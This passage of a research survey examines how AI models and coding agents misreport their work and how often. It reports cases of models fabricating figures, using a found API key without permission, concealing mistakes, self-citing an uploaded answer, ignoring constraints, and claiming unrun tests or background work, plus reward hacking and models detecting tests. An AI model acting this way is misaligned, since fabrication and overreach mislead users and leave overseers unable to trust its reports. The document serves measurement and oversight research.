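Users are also much more likely to notice and post about some kinds of misbehaviour than others. Suppose that agents wrongly delete files in 10,000 sessions and falsely claim to have run a check in another 10,000. Users notice 80% of the deletions and post about 2% of those they notice. They notice 2% of the false claims and post about 0.2% of those. They would then write 160 posts about deleted files and, on average, less than one about a false claim. A reader of these posts would conclude that agents often destroy data and almost never lie about testing, although both happen equally often.

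Striking cases are therefore heavily overrepresented in the public record. They also attract exaggeration and repeat posts, including 112 about a single inbox. A screenshot can be fake or leave out the instruction that provoked the behaviour. A shared chat link is better evidence because the user can't alter the conversation it shows. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told Opus 4.6 to give lower scores to reports that were jokes, promotions or unclear in context, but they accept that some inauthentic reports probably remain.

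Convincing false reports are less likely to appear in collections of cases, because users are less likely to notice them. Opus 4.6 told one user that it had saved their files, and the user discovered that this was false only because the data vanished. If an agent says it ran a test that it never ran, and the code happens to work, the user may never find out. Greenblatt often realised only later that a project had gone much worse than it had seemed.

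AI companies' data can also miss false results that users don't notice. A post on OpenAI's Alignment Blog describes conversations in which worsening user sentiment was a sign that something had gone wrong. In one, the assistant kept promising to work in the background and deliver results at set times, which it could not do, and it made up progress. User sentiment helps detect such cases when a missed delivery frustrates the user but, like developers' corrections in coding logs, it misses cases where the user is satisfied with false results.

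People who post on X about AI are also more likely than most to work in technology, so coding agents are probably overrepresented compared with chatbots in schools or hospitals. Many professional users cannot share transcripts of confidential work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the true rate is almost certainly higher than their data suggest. If most of the posts are authentic, there are surely many more cases than the 698 they found. But a count of cases does not establish a rate, and this one is compatible with both a high prevalence and a very low one.

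### The incidents OpenAI disclosed in September 2026

Companies can see far more cases than users can, but they too publish only a selection. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents and announced a new procedure for reporting when its models act against their instructions or intended values.

While answering routine questions about earnings figures in a California county, a model tried to use disposable email accounts and searched public code repositories for exposed API keys, the credentials that give a program access to a service (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It found a key and used it without permission, but still could not get the figures. It then made them up and presented them as facts from a legitimate source, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. After the failed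 search, the model had good reason to know it had no such source, so this looks like deception rather than an honest error.

Two other incidents involved misrepresentation. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, wrote instructions to conceal mistakes, invent missing historical data and hide mismatches between versions of a source. It put these instructions in its own summaries, the notes that carry information forward when a task outgrows the context window. In the other, a model correctly found the names of lakes above a certain size but could not provide the web citation the task required, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited the upload. The citation falsely implied an independent source. In the remaining incidents, a model told itself to ignore its constraints, and agents exchanged messages or files without permission.

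OpenAI's criteria for choosing these cases, quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures*, favour new ways of acting without authorisation or evading oversight, failures that cast doubt on a safeguard, and behaviour that challenges a published safety claim. The cases were therefore not chosen to be typical, and a model that only made up a figure in a familiar way might not qualify. All six involve unreleased research models or training runs, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Not solved*, so none shows what users of a released product encountered. OpenAI presented them as an initial set and not a comprehensive account, according to Yeni Safak's *OpenAI details six cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior*.

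We can't calculate a rate from the earnings case without knowing on how many similar tasks the model found the figures or admitted that it couldn't. The period is also unclear. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, reports that OpenAI said the behaviour came from roughly the past six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about eleven months before the announcement.

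As with users' posts, a case has to pass through several steps before it becomes public. Someone at OpenAI has to notice it and flag it, and reviewers have to decide that it merits disclosure. Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, while complex cases take longer. The company said it had been publishing such cases less often than it would like. If the procedure works, the number of disclosures should rise even if the models' behaviour stays the same, so an increase would not by itself show that the models had become worse.

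### What a single case can establish

One authentic case is enough to show that a behaviour occurs, although estimating its rate requires a denominator. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call their examples proofs of existence. If the transcript is real, the file that Opus 4.6 never saved is evidence that models fake their work outside situations contrived by researchers, which a sceptic could doubt before such cases appeared. For this purpose it doesn't matter that the user was unusual or that the case was striking enough to post.

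Cases also show researchers what to measure, because people can only tell a monitor to look for behaviour they already know about. A developer that had thought only of invented sources might not look for a model that publishes its own answer in order to cite it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found models that wrongly concluded a real user was testing them and changed their answers because of it. They suggest investigating whether such mistaken beliefs lead to more misbehaviour, which researchers could test under controlled conditions.

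Outsiders can collect public cases without a company's permission and can reveal what it has not disclosed. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. Their evidence included the wiki's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised the reporting framework that it published later that month, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that some safety researchers still had doubts about a voluntary framework. They can use public evidence to check such a framework for omissions, but only when agents leave traces outside the company's systems, which an invented earnings figure in an internal test does not.

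## Simulated deployments and rates by type of misrepresentation

OpenAI can calculate rates of misrepresentation for ChatGPT because it knows the total number of answers, which collections of public cases lack. In June 2026 it published rates for eight types of misrepresentation, based on about 1.3 million conversations with its GPT-5 series of models. The four most common types each appeared in two or three of every 1,000 answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI mainly wanted to predict such rates before a model's release by simulating its deployment. For GPT-5.4, the simulation correctly forecast a threefold rise in false claims about tools but missed a threefold rise in faked web searches.

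### How the simulation works

Williams and colleagues take a real user's conversation with an older model, cut it off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next answer. It writes only one answer, so the simulation can't show how the user would have reacted or what the model would have done next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

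An automated audit then searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add any important ones, finalise the instructions for a grader, and have it label every simulated answer. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also read the model's reasoning when judging misrepresentation. The forecast for each type is the share of simulated answers given that label. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same grader with the same instructions on real conversations and compare the results.

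The conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The sample leaves out ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, temporary chats, OpenAI employees and the API that other companies use to build products. It also leaves out conversations with file attachments, for technical reasons.

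These exclusions probably remove some of the work in which false reports are most likely. A model asked to summarize a long uploaded contract could claim to have read pages it skipped, and an agent working for hours in Codex has many more opportunities to make false claims about its work. The rates describe ordinary ChatGPT conversations without attachments, so they may be too low for OpenAI's products as a whole.

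### The rates for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 types of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful responses to vulnerable users, and one is the model stating in its reasoning that it is being tested. The table shows how many answers were flagged for each of the other eight per 100,000 turns (a turn here is one answer from the model).

| Type | What the grader looks for | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
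|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Presenting information as true when the reasoning indicates that it is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | Claiming to have done the task or answered the question without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
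| Lying about tools | Misstating what a tool returned, or inventing results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | Using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | Claiming first-hand experiences, possessions or contacts | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Confirmation hacking | Asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
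| Claiming background work | Telling the user it is working in the background when it is not | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Sum of the eight | | 953.7 | 997.4 | 1,130.6 |

The measured rates for GPT-5.4 add up to 1.13% of turns. A single answer can be flagged for more than one type of misrepresentation. For example, an answer that invents a tool's output and then declares the job done could count under two types. The share of answers with at least one flag is therefore between 0.32%, the rate of the most common type, and 1.13%.

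Some of the eight types are not misrepresentations of work. A needless request for confirmation contains no false claim, and a model that claims to own a dog is lying, but not about its work. Fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty are often more about the world than about what the model did. The types most directly about the model's own actions are false completion, false claims about tools, false background work and calculator hacking. Their rates add up to 0.51% of turns, with a lower bound of 0.26%. Someone who received 400 answers from GPT-5.4 in a month would get one or two flagged for these types on average, if their use resembled the sample.

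These rates still count answers that a grader flagged, which may include false alarms. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, but they don't give precision and recall for each type. If the grader wrongly flagged one innocent answer in 5,000, false alarms would make up about 10% of the flags for lying about tools but 57% of those for calculator hacking. A close match between the forecast and measured rates can't rule out such errors, because the same grader produced both.

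Measured rates depend heavily on the method. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an earlier measurement in which GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of production traffic, where deception means that an answer misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. GPT-5.2's eight rates in the table add up to 0.95%, so at most 0.95% of its answers were flagged, and fewer if some had more than one flag. The card's figure is at least 1.7 times as high. Its measurement included reward hacking, used other monitors, and drew on trials in which some users received GPT-5.2 before its full release. The 1.13% for GPT-5.4 is therefore not comparable with GPT-5's 2.1% either.

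### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaved as if it had searched the web. A user might think the answer came from web sources. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking and says that its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest for any misaligned behaviour in the study. That would put it above the 322 per 100,000 for fabricated facts in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2's rate of calculator hacking was only 11 per 100,000.

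OpenAI's researchers did not have calculator hacking on their list before GPT-5.1, so no grader checked for it. When Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's deployment from older conversations, their automated audit found it. OpenAI could therefore have discovered the problem before release, even though the older model's answers did not contain it. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour that the researchers knew about by then. An audit might do much worse on a rare or subtle one.

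The simulation then greatly underestimated the same behaviour in GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. It also forecast a large drop from GPT-5.2's rate of 11, but the rate more than tripled.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate answers in its own real conversations. Because the model and the requests were the same as in production, any difference in the rates, apart from chance, had to come from the simulated environment. They also compared these simulated answers with GPT-5.4's simulated answers in GPT-5.2's conversations, which showed how much error came from using requests addressed to an older model.

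The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was generating the answers through different software from that which serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since corrected. A browser that behaves differently in the simulation could easily make a model more or less likely to misuse it. But in the same environment, the forecast for lying about tools was only 4% too low, even though that behaviour also depends on tools.

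### The forecasts against a guess of no change

Across 60 comparisons covering GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured rates on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, such as a forecast of 15 per 100,000 when the true rate is 10. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some types of misrepresentation are always far more common than others, so even a crude forecast would tend to rank them correctly.

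A harder test is whether the simulation predicts GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than the assumption that each will equal GPT-5.2's. Williams and colleagues publicly registered this test and its scoring rule before they looked at the outcomes. They filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. According to the paper, nobody on the team inspected the outcomes until the next day.

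The scoring rule measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were right. For a forecast rate *p*, and *K* flagged answers out of *N*, it is

**score = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N***

and a lower score is better. Errors on common types usually cost more than errors of the same proportion on rare ones.

The simulation scored better than the no-change guess on 11 of the 20 types, but its average score was slightly worse. The test gave a p-value of 0.66, which is no evidence of an advantage. A few types largely determined the result. With score differences multiplied by 100,000, the simulation lost 100 points on fabricated facts and 57 on calculator hacking, and gained 97 on lying about tools. Over all 20 types, it lost 65. Among the eight types of misrepresentation, it beat the no-change guess on only three: lying about tools, confirmation hacking and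 claiming background work.

Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which makes a guess of no change hard to beat. Eleven of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation's forecast was closer than the no-change guess for eight of them. It was closer for only three of the nine that changed less. This is some evidence that the simulation is useful for larger changes, where a developer most needs a warning. But a developer can't know in advance which rates will change, and selecting the rates that did change favors the simulation, because the no-change guess is bound to be wrong about them.

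The researchers also found two mistakes in their data after seeing the outcomes. One was that they had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. This made the simulation look better, because its forecast of 127 was closer than 74 to the true figure of 322. Before the corrections, the simulation led on 12 types and had the better average score, though even that lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.20).

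The other mistake affected a rival forecast based on "challenging prompts", the difficult real prompts in OpenAI's system cards. The researchers made an error when converting the results on these prompts into expected production rates, which made the rival forecast less accurate than it should have been. After they corrected it, the simulation was more accurate than the rival on six of the nine types, down from eight, and the p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047. They made the correction after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmation. All nine types concern disallowed content, so this comparison does not test forecasts of false reports. The paper reports the results at each stage of correction.

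The April forecasts would have been a mixed guide for a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4. They correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but they also suggested that fabricated facts would fall by half, and the rate rose by a fifth. In its March system card, OpenAI took the estimates from its first pilot as a further sign that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely. Lying about tools then rose from about one answer in 1,500 to one in 480, which is still uncommon but is a large relative increase in one of the types most relevant to misrepresentation of work.

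### Variation within one deployment

A model's rate of misrepresentation can change during its deployment. Williams and colleagues calculated weekly rates for the earlier models in the series, leaving out weeks with unusually small samples. At the median across types, rates varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Among the largest changes, roughly the top quarter, those between models were bigger.

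The weekly variation could have several causes. Users may ask for different things in term time and in the holidays, and OpenAI updates the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives its models and makes other adjustments during a deployment. The researchers could not separate these influences, so the variation doesn't show that the models themselves became more or less honest.

This variation limits what the comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 can show. GPT-5.4's rates come from two weeks in March 2026, and GPT-5.2's from about seven weeks that included Christmas and New Year. The samples are large, so random error is small. For example, GPT-5.4's rate for misrepresenting work completion is based on about 1,800 flagged answers, so chance would move it by only about 5% either way. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise in fabricated facts from 268 to 322, but different requests or a change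 in ChatGPT's instructions could.

The threefold increase in lying about tools is easier to attribute to the new model, because large changes were more typical of a switch between models than of one deployment. The simulation also predicted the increase using GPT-5.2's old conversations. The users' requests in those conversations were already fixed, so a change in requests can't explain why the forecast was so much higher than GPT-5.2's rate.

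The variation also affects which conversations a developer should choose for the next simulation. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period, partly to even out seasonal differences. Their later analysis suggested that using only the most recent weeks might have been better, because those conversations should be more like the ones the new model will encounter.

### Whether models take ordinary traffic for a test

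Simulation may also reduce the distortion that occurs when a model recognises a test. To check this, Williams and colleagues asked a separate instance of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from real use or from an evaluation.

| Transcripts from GPT-5.2 | Classified as an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% |
| Conventional evaluations | 99–100% |

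The conventional evaluations included maths competition questions, software repairs and tests for scheming. Their format often made them recognisable as evaluations, for example through an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 wrongly classified as evaluations came from users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments.

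This result shows what a model can recognise when asked, not what it thinks about while working. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for explicit remarks that it was in an alignment test. They found such remarks in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of runs in the scheming tests. Almost all of the remarks in the scheming tests came from one large test about sabotaging safety research, where they appeared in 44% of runs. In 13 of the other 14 scheming tests, they appeared in at most 4% of runs.

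A broader measure counted what the researchers call metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model's behaviour. A model can do this without writing that it is in a test. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, but in 76% of runs in tests of reward hacking.

On all of these measures, simulated conversations were much closer to real ones than conventional alignment tests were, so awareness of being tested probably doesn't explain the simulation's errors in the GPT-5 series. But the evidence covers only GPT-5.2, and the measures based on reasoning can't detect suspicions that the model doesn't write down.

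### Types too rare to find

Williams and colleagues also predicted that their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations would find no new type of misaligned behaviour at a rate above 2.86 cases per 100,000 turns, and it found none. That threshold follows from the sample size and a few assumptions.

The researchers assumed that the audit would detect any new type with at least ten cases among the roughly 700,000 conversations. They allowed for up to ten new types and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves a 0.5% chance for each. A type that occurs 2.86 times per 100,000 turns would appear 20 times in the sample on average, but fewer than ten times in about 0.5% of such samples. A rarer type would be more likely to appear fewer than ten times and be missed.

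The weak point is the assumption that the audit always identifies a new type once it has ten examples. The only positive evidence for this is calculator hacking, which was much more common. If the audit detected only one in five examples of a subtler behaviour, the sample would need to contain about 100 cases for the same chance of detecting ten, and the threshold would be about 14 per 100,000.

The threshold also applies to the check after release. A pre-release simulation based on about 200,000 conversations from the previous model would contain only about six cases of a behaviour at that frequency. Under the same ten-case rule, the threshold for a sample of that size would be about 10 per 100,000. GPT-5.4's false claims of background work are rarer than this, so the audit could have missed them before release if they had been a new type.

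Measuring a known type is easier than discovering a new one because the grader already has instructions to look for it. OpenAI can therefore put the limit for measurement at one in 200,000 messages, far below the threshold for reliable discovery. Even a behaviour too rare to find can affect many people. If a service handled 100 million turns a day, a rate of 2.86 cases per 100,000 turns would mean almost 3,000 cases daily.

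### Forecasts for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI kept using the method for later releases. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that some types of deception became more common than in GPT-5.4 Thinking and others less common. The rate of fabricated facts appeared to rise, but OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details from the conversations had caused false positives. It also warned of meaningful bias in the estimates, because GPT-5.4's simulated rates differed from its real ones on the same conversations.

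OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a partial remedy for disallowed content. OpenAI simulated both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and compared the two simulations, so that a flaw in the simulation would affect both models. It also compared GPT-5.5's simulated rates with its real ones, and the median error was a factor of 1.2. This suggests that the simulated environment had become more realistic, but the figure does not cover false reports.

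According to the July card, OpenAI had changed its software so much since April that it could not fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the measured rates. In April, it estimated that about 56 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.5's answers would violate its harassment policy. In July, it estimated 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when it simulated both models with the new software, it found no significant difference in harassment, so most of the sixfold gap must come from changes in measurement. Rates of false reports could shift between cards for the same reason, so a developer needs to measure the older model again whenever its method changes.

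### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can run the same kind of simulation on public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested this approach with WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's creators had offered free access to older ChatGPT models to people who agreed to the release of their conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had newer models write the final answers in about 100,000 of these conversations. Both work on OpenAI's simulations, so they could compare the results with OpenAI's production rates, which an outsider could not have done.

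The old WildChat conversations still produced useful forecasts. Williams and colleagues report that, for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given type of misrepresentation 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Simulations based on WildChat reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although no model in the original conversations could have behaved that way.

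WildChat gives much worse forecasts for most of the false reports relevant here. Sheahan and Carroll singled out six types as most relevant to agents: false completion, false claims of background work, fabricated facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealed uncertainty. Forecasts for these were significantly worse than for the remaining types. The post reports errors about 37 times as large, which is hard to reconcile with its average error of 3.6-fold for misaligned behaviour as a whole. The size of the gap is therefore unclear, but it is plausible that forecasts for these types were worse. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting, so few involved long jobs that a model could leave unfinished.

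Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies, which rarely have access to each other's data. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag misaligned answers. The resulting ranking is a poor measure of false reports in particular, because the judge could flag any kind of misalignment. It may also favour OpenAI's models, since the judge was an OpenAI model. The ranking hardly changed when the researchers used o3 as the judge instead, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

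Outsiders face a further difficulty because companies generally don't publish their models' raw reasoning. To estimate the effect, Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading with the reasoning hidden but the tool calls and final answers visible. The average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. In Williams and colleagues' analysis, which covers fewer models, it rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference in forecast quality was not statistically significant.

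Removing the reasoning increased the error more than average for some types. For concealed uncertainty, the error became about three times as large, because a confident answer looks much the same whether or not the model had doubts. Calculator hacking should be easier to recognise without the reasoning, since the tool call shows a calculation where the model implied a search. Fabricated facts are between the two in difficulty, because an outsider can often check that a statement is false but not whether the model's reasoning indicated that it was false.

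## Coding agents in company traffic and public sessions

OpenAI's simulated ChatGPT conversations left out Codex, where an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it sums up its work in a few lines. Rates for coding agents come mainly from OpenAI's monitoring of the agents its employees use and from SWE-chat, a collection of thousands of sessions published by developers. One study of SWE-chat found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions, and another found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of work reports. The two results are compatible because the studies used very different thresholds.

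### OpenAI's monitoring of its employees' agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. After each session ends, GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the record, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and sends suspicious cases to people for review, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). In about five months the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work), more than 99.9% of the traffic, according to Shapiro's *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (2026).

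OpenAI called three kinds of misbehaviour "common", meaning that each occurred in less than 1% of traffic. One was deception, where an agent misstates which tools it used, what they returned or whether it finished the task. As Shapiro describes it, this category largely overlaps with misrepresentation of work and doesn't require proof that the agent knew its statement was false. Another was concealing uncertainty, where the agent's answer omits doubts that appear in its reasoning. The third was circumventing restrictions, which need not involve a false statement. Reward hacking was less common than any of these.

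"Less than 1%" is only an upper bound, so the true rate could be 0.9% or 0.01%. That difference is large at this scale. If 0.5% of 20 million trajectories contained deception, that would be 100,000 trajectories.

About 1,000 conversations triggered an alert of moderate severity, and none triggered the highest level. Many of the alerts came from staff who were trying to provoke misbehaviour. Fewer than one in 10,000 trajectories triggered an alert, but this does not measure how often the agents made false reports, since OpenAI has said that overclaiming success is most often low severity.

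The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, as well as others. This is weak evidence of high recall, because employees can report only what they notice, and a convincing false claim from an agent is easy to miss. OpenAI said it could not yet say how many cases its monitor misses in real traffic.

The March rates also can't be combined with later ones to show a trend. The three common types together made up less than 3% of traffic, and the other types were rarer. In the simulation for the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI's monitor flagged low-severity misalignment in 19.46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's Codex tasks. Sol is a newer model, but a different threshold or unit of counting may explain more of the gap than any change in behaviour.

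### Replaying employees' sessions

Williams and colleagues tested whether simulated deployment could forecast such rates for a new model. They used about 120,000 Codex trajectories from OpenAI employees, chosen at random from those where the company had the full state of the code.

Coding sessions are harder to replay than chats because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. The researchers therefore had a second language model imitate the tools. This second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from the time of that session, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

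To check how realistic the simulations were, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is no better than guessing.

When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, each type of misbehaviour occurred at about the same rate as in the real ones. This is encouraging given the errors in the ChatGPT simulation, which the researchers traced mainly to an unrealistic environment. They then forecast GPT-5.5's rates by having it continue the same sessions. The match for GPT-5.4 does not validate that forecast, because a new model may do a task differently, which makes the original session less useful for simulating the tools.

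### Who contributes to SWE-chat

Outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's sessions, so independent studies rely on sessions that developers choose to publish. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected the sessions in *SWE-chat* from developers who use Entire, an open-source tool that records coding-agent sessions and links them to the resulting code changes. The developers had opted into public logging and worked on public repositories whose licences allow redistribution. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 user prompts and about 2 million tool calls.

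These developers are early adopters of a new tool, and none of the sessions come from a company's private code. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. The deleted test in Zhang's example seems to come from that repository too, since the test's name refers to an Entire checkpoint.

The collection also leaves out some failures, because a session's log never reaches the public repository if the developer throws away everything the agent produced. The recorded sessions average 73.2 out of 100 on Baumann and colleagues' measure of success. They calculated that the average would fall to 58.6 if abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and scored zero. False reports may be common in abandoned sessions too, in which case every rate from SWE-chat is too low for these developers' work as a whole.

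Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounted for 85% of sessions in the collection's first release in April 2026 and 68.8% in the September release. The share of agent-written code that ended up in the developers' commits rose from 44.3% to 59.4% between the releases. Agents may have improved, but the September release also has more than three times as many sessions and different contributors, so the rise can't be attributed to the agents alone.

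### Counting developers' objections

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, by Tang and colleagues, is the largest study to use SWE-chat. It combines 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. The researchers counted a problem only if the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. GPT-5.4 read each session and recorded these problems with supporting quotations. In a second pass, it rejected 46% of its records because the conversation did not support them, leaving 16,118.

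Two experts then reviewed 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% to be genuine (95% confidence interval: 89% to 96%). They also rated how completely the records covered the problems developers had raised in 30 sessions, with an average score of 1.77 out of 2. GPT-5.4 also sorted the episodes by type, and its labels matched the experts' in 84% of a sample of 100.

In 22.58% of the episodes that developers complained about, the agent had misreported the status of its own work, for instance by saying an upload had succeeded when the next message showed it had failed. That is about 3,640 episodes in 20,574 sessions, or 18 per 100 sessions. Since one session can contain several such episodes, at most 18% of sessions had a recorded one.

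False reports made up a larger share of the problems in command-line sessions (27%) than in code editors (20%), but they occurred less often per turn. Developers using the command line objected less often overall, with 0.051 problems per turn compared with 0.132 in editors. Multiplying each share by its problem rate gives roughly 1.4 false reports per 100 turns on the command line and 2.7 in editors.

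Tang and colleagues also found that false reports grew as a share of all problems between February 2025 and April 2026, and Yang and colleagues cite this growth when they call unfaithful reporting a growing concern. But the total number of problems per turn fell over the same period, so false reports may not have become more frequent. For example, if the total halves while the share rises from 20% to 25%, false reports per turn fall by more than a third. The growth in share was also not statistically significant within either command-line or editor sessions alone, so part of it may come from the increasing number of command-line sessions in the data.

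### Counting severe cases

Zhang and her colleagues at Transluce had a language model judge whole sessions, whether or not the user objected. They defined overselling as an agent making overconfident, misleading or false statements, such as declaring an incomplete task done or concealing errors that were still occurring. To count as severe, a case had to be flagrant or consequential. A case was flagrant if it was blatant and persistent, or if it showed evidence of malicious intent. It was consequential if the agent's actions had significant results, such as damage that is hard to reverse or unreviewed code going straight into production.

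Anthropic's Claude Fable drafted the judge's instructions from a description and human-annotated sessions, and the researchers rewrote them where necessary. They took particular care to avoid false positives among the severe cases. As a result, the judge probably misses some borderline cases, and its severe rate is more likely too low than too high.

The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions, or about 86. The rate in 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions was 0.1%, which given rounding could be two to five cases. Chance cannot explain a difference this large in samples of this size, but Transluce's agents were not necessarily more honest. Its staff may have given them different tasks, used different models or supervised them more closely. What counts as severe also depends partly on the workplace, because an agent that can push code to production has more opportunities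 to make a consequential false report than one whose changes all go through review.

### Checking one report at a time

Yang and colleagues checked individual claims against what the agent had done. They drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and looked for one work report in each. Thirty-three sessions had no suitable report, 16 reports did not describe work, and it was unclear whether another 16 did, which left 435 reports.

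A claim was unfaithful if it contradicted the agent's records or clearly went beyond what they established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Including all 16 unclear reports in the sample would have put the rate between 35.9% and 39.5%.

The table sets the three studies side by side. The last column is the 95% range that follows from the sample size.

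| Study | What counts | Share of what | Who or what decides | Result | Range from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | False status report that the developer objects to | All problems developers objected to | GPT-5.4, checked by experts on samples | 22.58% of 16,118 | 21.9–23.2% |
| Zhang, SWE-chat | Severe overselling | Sessions | Language-model judge | 1.8% of 4,788 | 1.4–2.2% |
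| Zhang, Transluce | Severe overselling | Sessions | The same judge | 0.1% of 3,627 | About 0.02–0.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | Any false or unsupported claim about the work | Work reports, one per session | One researcher, verified by another | 37.24% of 435 | 33–42% |

These ranges assume that the items are independent. Sessions from the same repository often share a developer, an agent and a kind of task, so the real uncertainty is larger. In the largest study, errors in GPT-5.4's labels probably affect the results far more than sampling error does.

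Yang and colleagues say their 37.24% describes the reports they sampled, not all of SWE-chat. They took one report per session, so a report from a long session was less likely to be selected than one from a short session. They also left out sessions they had used in earlier development, along with related ones, which may have removed some sessions with known false reports. Some claims remained unresolved or never reached the annotators, so the true share in the sample could be higher.

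### Unfaithful reports that need not be lies

In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a user wanted an agent to merge changes into a pull request, which is a proposal to add code to a project. The agent merged them, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request was tracking a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent's first fix also failed, and it discovered only later where its work had gone. This looks more like an honest mistake about the destination than an attempt to mislead.

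In another case, an agent rebuilt a plugin for OpenCode, a coding tool. The plugin passed a startup test in 19 milliseconds, but the test used a stand-in for OpenCode's real services. The agent told the user that the plugin "should start normally" and would not hang. The user tried it immediately and it hung. The test had given no sign that the plugin would fail, but it was not enough evidence for the agent's assurance. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would have given the test result and said that startup in OpenCode had not yet been checked.

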